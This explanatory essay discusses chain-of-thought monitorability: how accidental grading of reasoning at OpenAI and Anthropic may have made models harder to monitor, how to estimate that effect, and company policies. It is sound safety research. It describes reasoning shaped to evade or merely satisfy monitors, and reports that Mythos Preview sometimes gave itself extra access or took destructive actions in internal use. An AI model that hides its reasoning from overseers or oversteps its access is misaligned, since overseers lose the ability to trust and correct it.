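Both the grading and the rest of the training can change a model's monitorability. Separating their effects requires a matched model that had the same training without the grading. Without that comparison, a constant monitorability score doesn't show that the grading had no effect. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the agent trained without a penalty became more open about its plans over time. If GPT-5.4 Thinking would have done the same without grading, its score could have stayed constant because the grading cancelled out that gain.

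The rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant is the closest of these cases to a matched comparison, and it makes a large effect on that model's average score unlikely. It provides little evidence about rare admissions, unless OpenAI also searched for them, or about GPT-5.4 Thinking, which relies much more on written reasoning.

Anthropic's error suggests a cheaper comparison, because it affected only some kinds of task. A comment under Redwood Research's article wonders whether the models have less control over their reasoning in software engineering, which was not affected, than in the tasks that were. Let A be the monitorability score on affected tasks and B the score on unaffected ones, with 0 for an earlier model trained without the error and 1 for the affected model. An estimate of the effect is then

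(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

The second bracket removes any change that would have happened in both kinds of task, such as the effect of better pretraining. But habits learned on office work can spread to coding. If the grading lowered the score by 0.10 on office work and by 0.05 on coding, this estimate would be only 0.05. The calculation also assumes that other improvements affect both kinds of task equally, but a more capable model might stop needing written steps for office work sooner than for difficult programming.

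An untreated earlier model may also be hard to find. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says some of the first models in this chain had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Redwood Research thinks this kind of inheritance, and the spread of habits from graded outputs to reasoning, could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading. It also guesses that Claude writes out less of its reasoning than OpenAI's models largely because Anthropic's training has in effect discouraged it from doing so, though not mainly through the three incidents.

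*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) made models' reasoning less informative in several ways, including training models to compress it and training directly against a monitor. Further training that encouraged the reasoning to retain information about the output largely restored monitorability, but it also improved monitorability in models whose reasoning hadn't been damaged. So if the same training made GPT-5.4 Thinking or Mythos Preview more monitorable, that wouldn't prove that the grading had harmed them.

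### Current policies

Both companies say they try to avoid putting training pressure on the reasoning. In April 2026, OpenAI said it aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on the chain of thought. This leaves room for weak pressure, and OpenAI hasn't established how much is safe. It also said it will publish monitorability results for new frontier reasoning models for as long as monitoring the chain of thought remains important to its safety strategy, and it added results for o3 and three versions of GPT-5 to documents it had already published.

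The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, similarly recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers publish evaluations of monitorability and, other things being equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice".

Anthropic says it doesn't train against any monitor that reads a model's reasoning or activations, with two exceptions for Mythos Preview. One was the technical error, and the other was the deliberate use of filters with access to the reasoning to select some of the transcripts for supervised fine-tuning. Like the earlier example of discarding flagged lies, this filtering selects by rejection, and it could favour transcripts whose reasoning only looks acceptable.

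Anthropic uses what its monitors find but tries to keep the monitors separate from training. When a monitor flags a problem, researchers build a small evaluation that reproduces it, then try to fix it with training data unlike either the evaluation or the cases the monitor found. For example, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself extra access or took destructive actions during early internal use. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour and gave no reward for completing the task, so a model that did the same thing covertly would gain nothing. This doesn't remove the selection effect that worried Baker and colleagues, because developers still fix only the problems they notice.

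If a model's reasoning became harder to monitor, OpenAI's safety arguments would weaken more than Anthropic's. Wang, Low and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, the arguments it makes that a model is safe enough to use, while Redwood Research observes that Anthropic's risk report relies on it much less. But OpenAI no longer depends on written reasoning alone. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) explains that activation probes are now the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work and further automated investigation. A policy that protects only the chain of thought would still let developers train against those probes.
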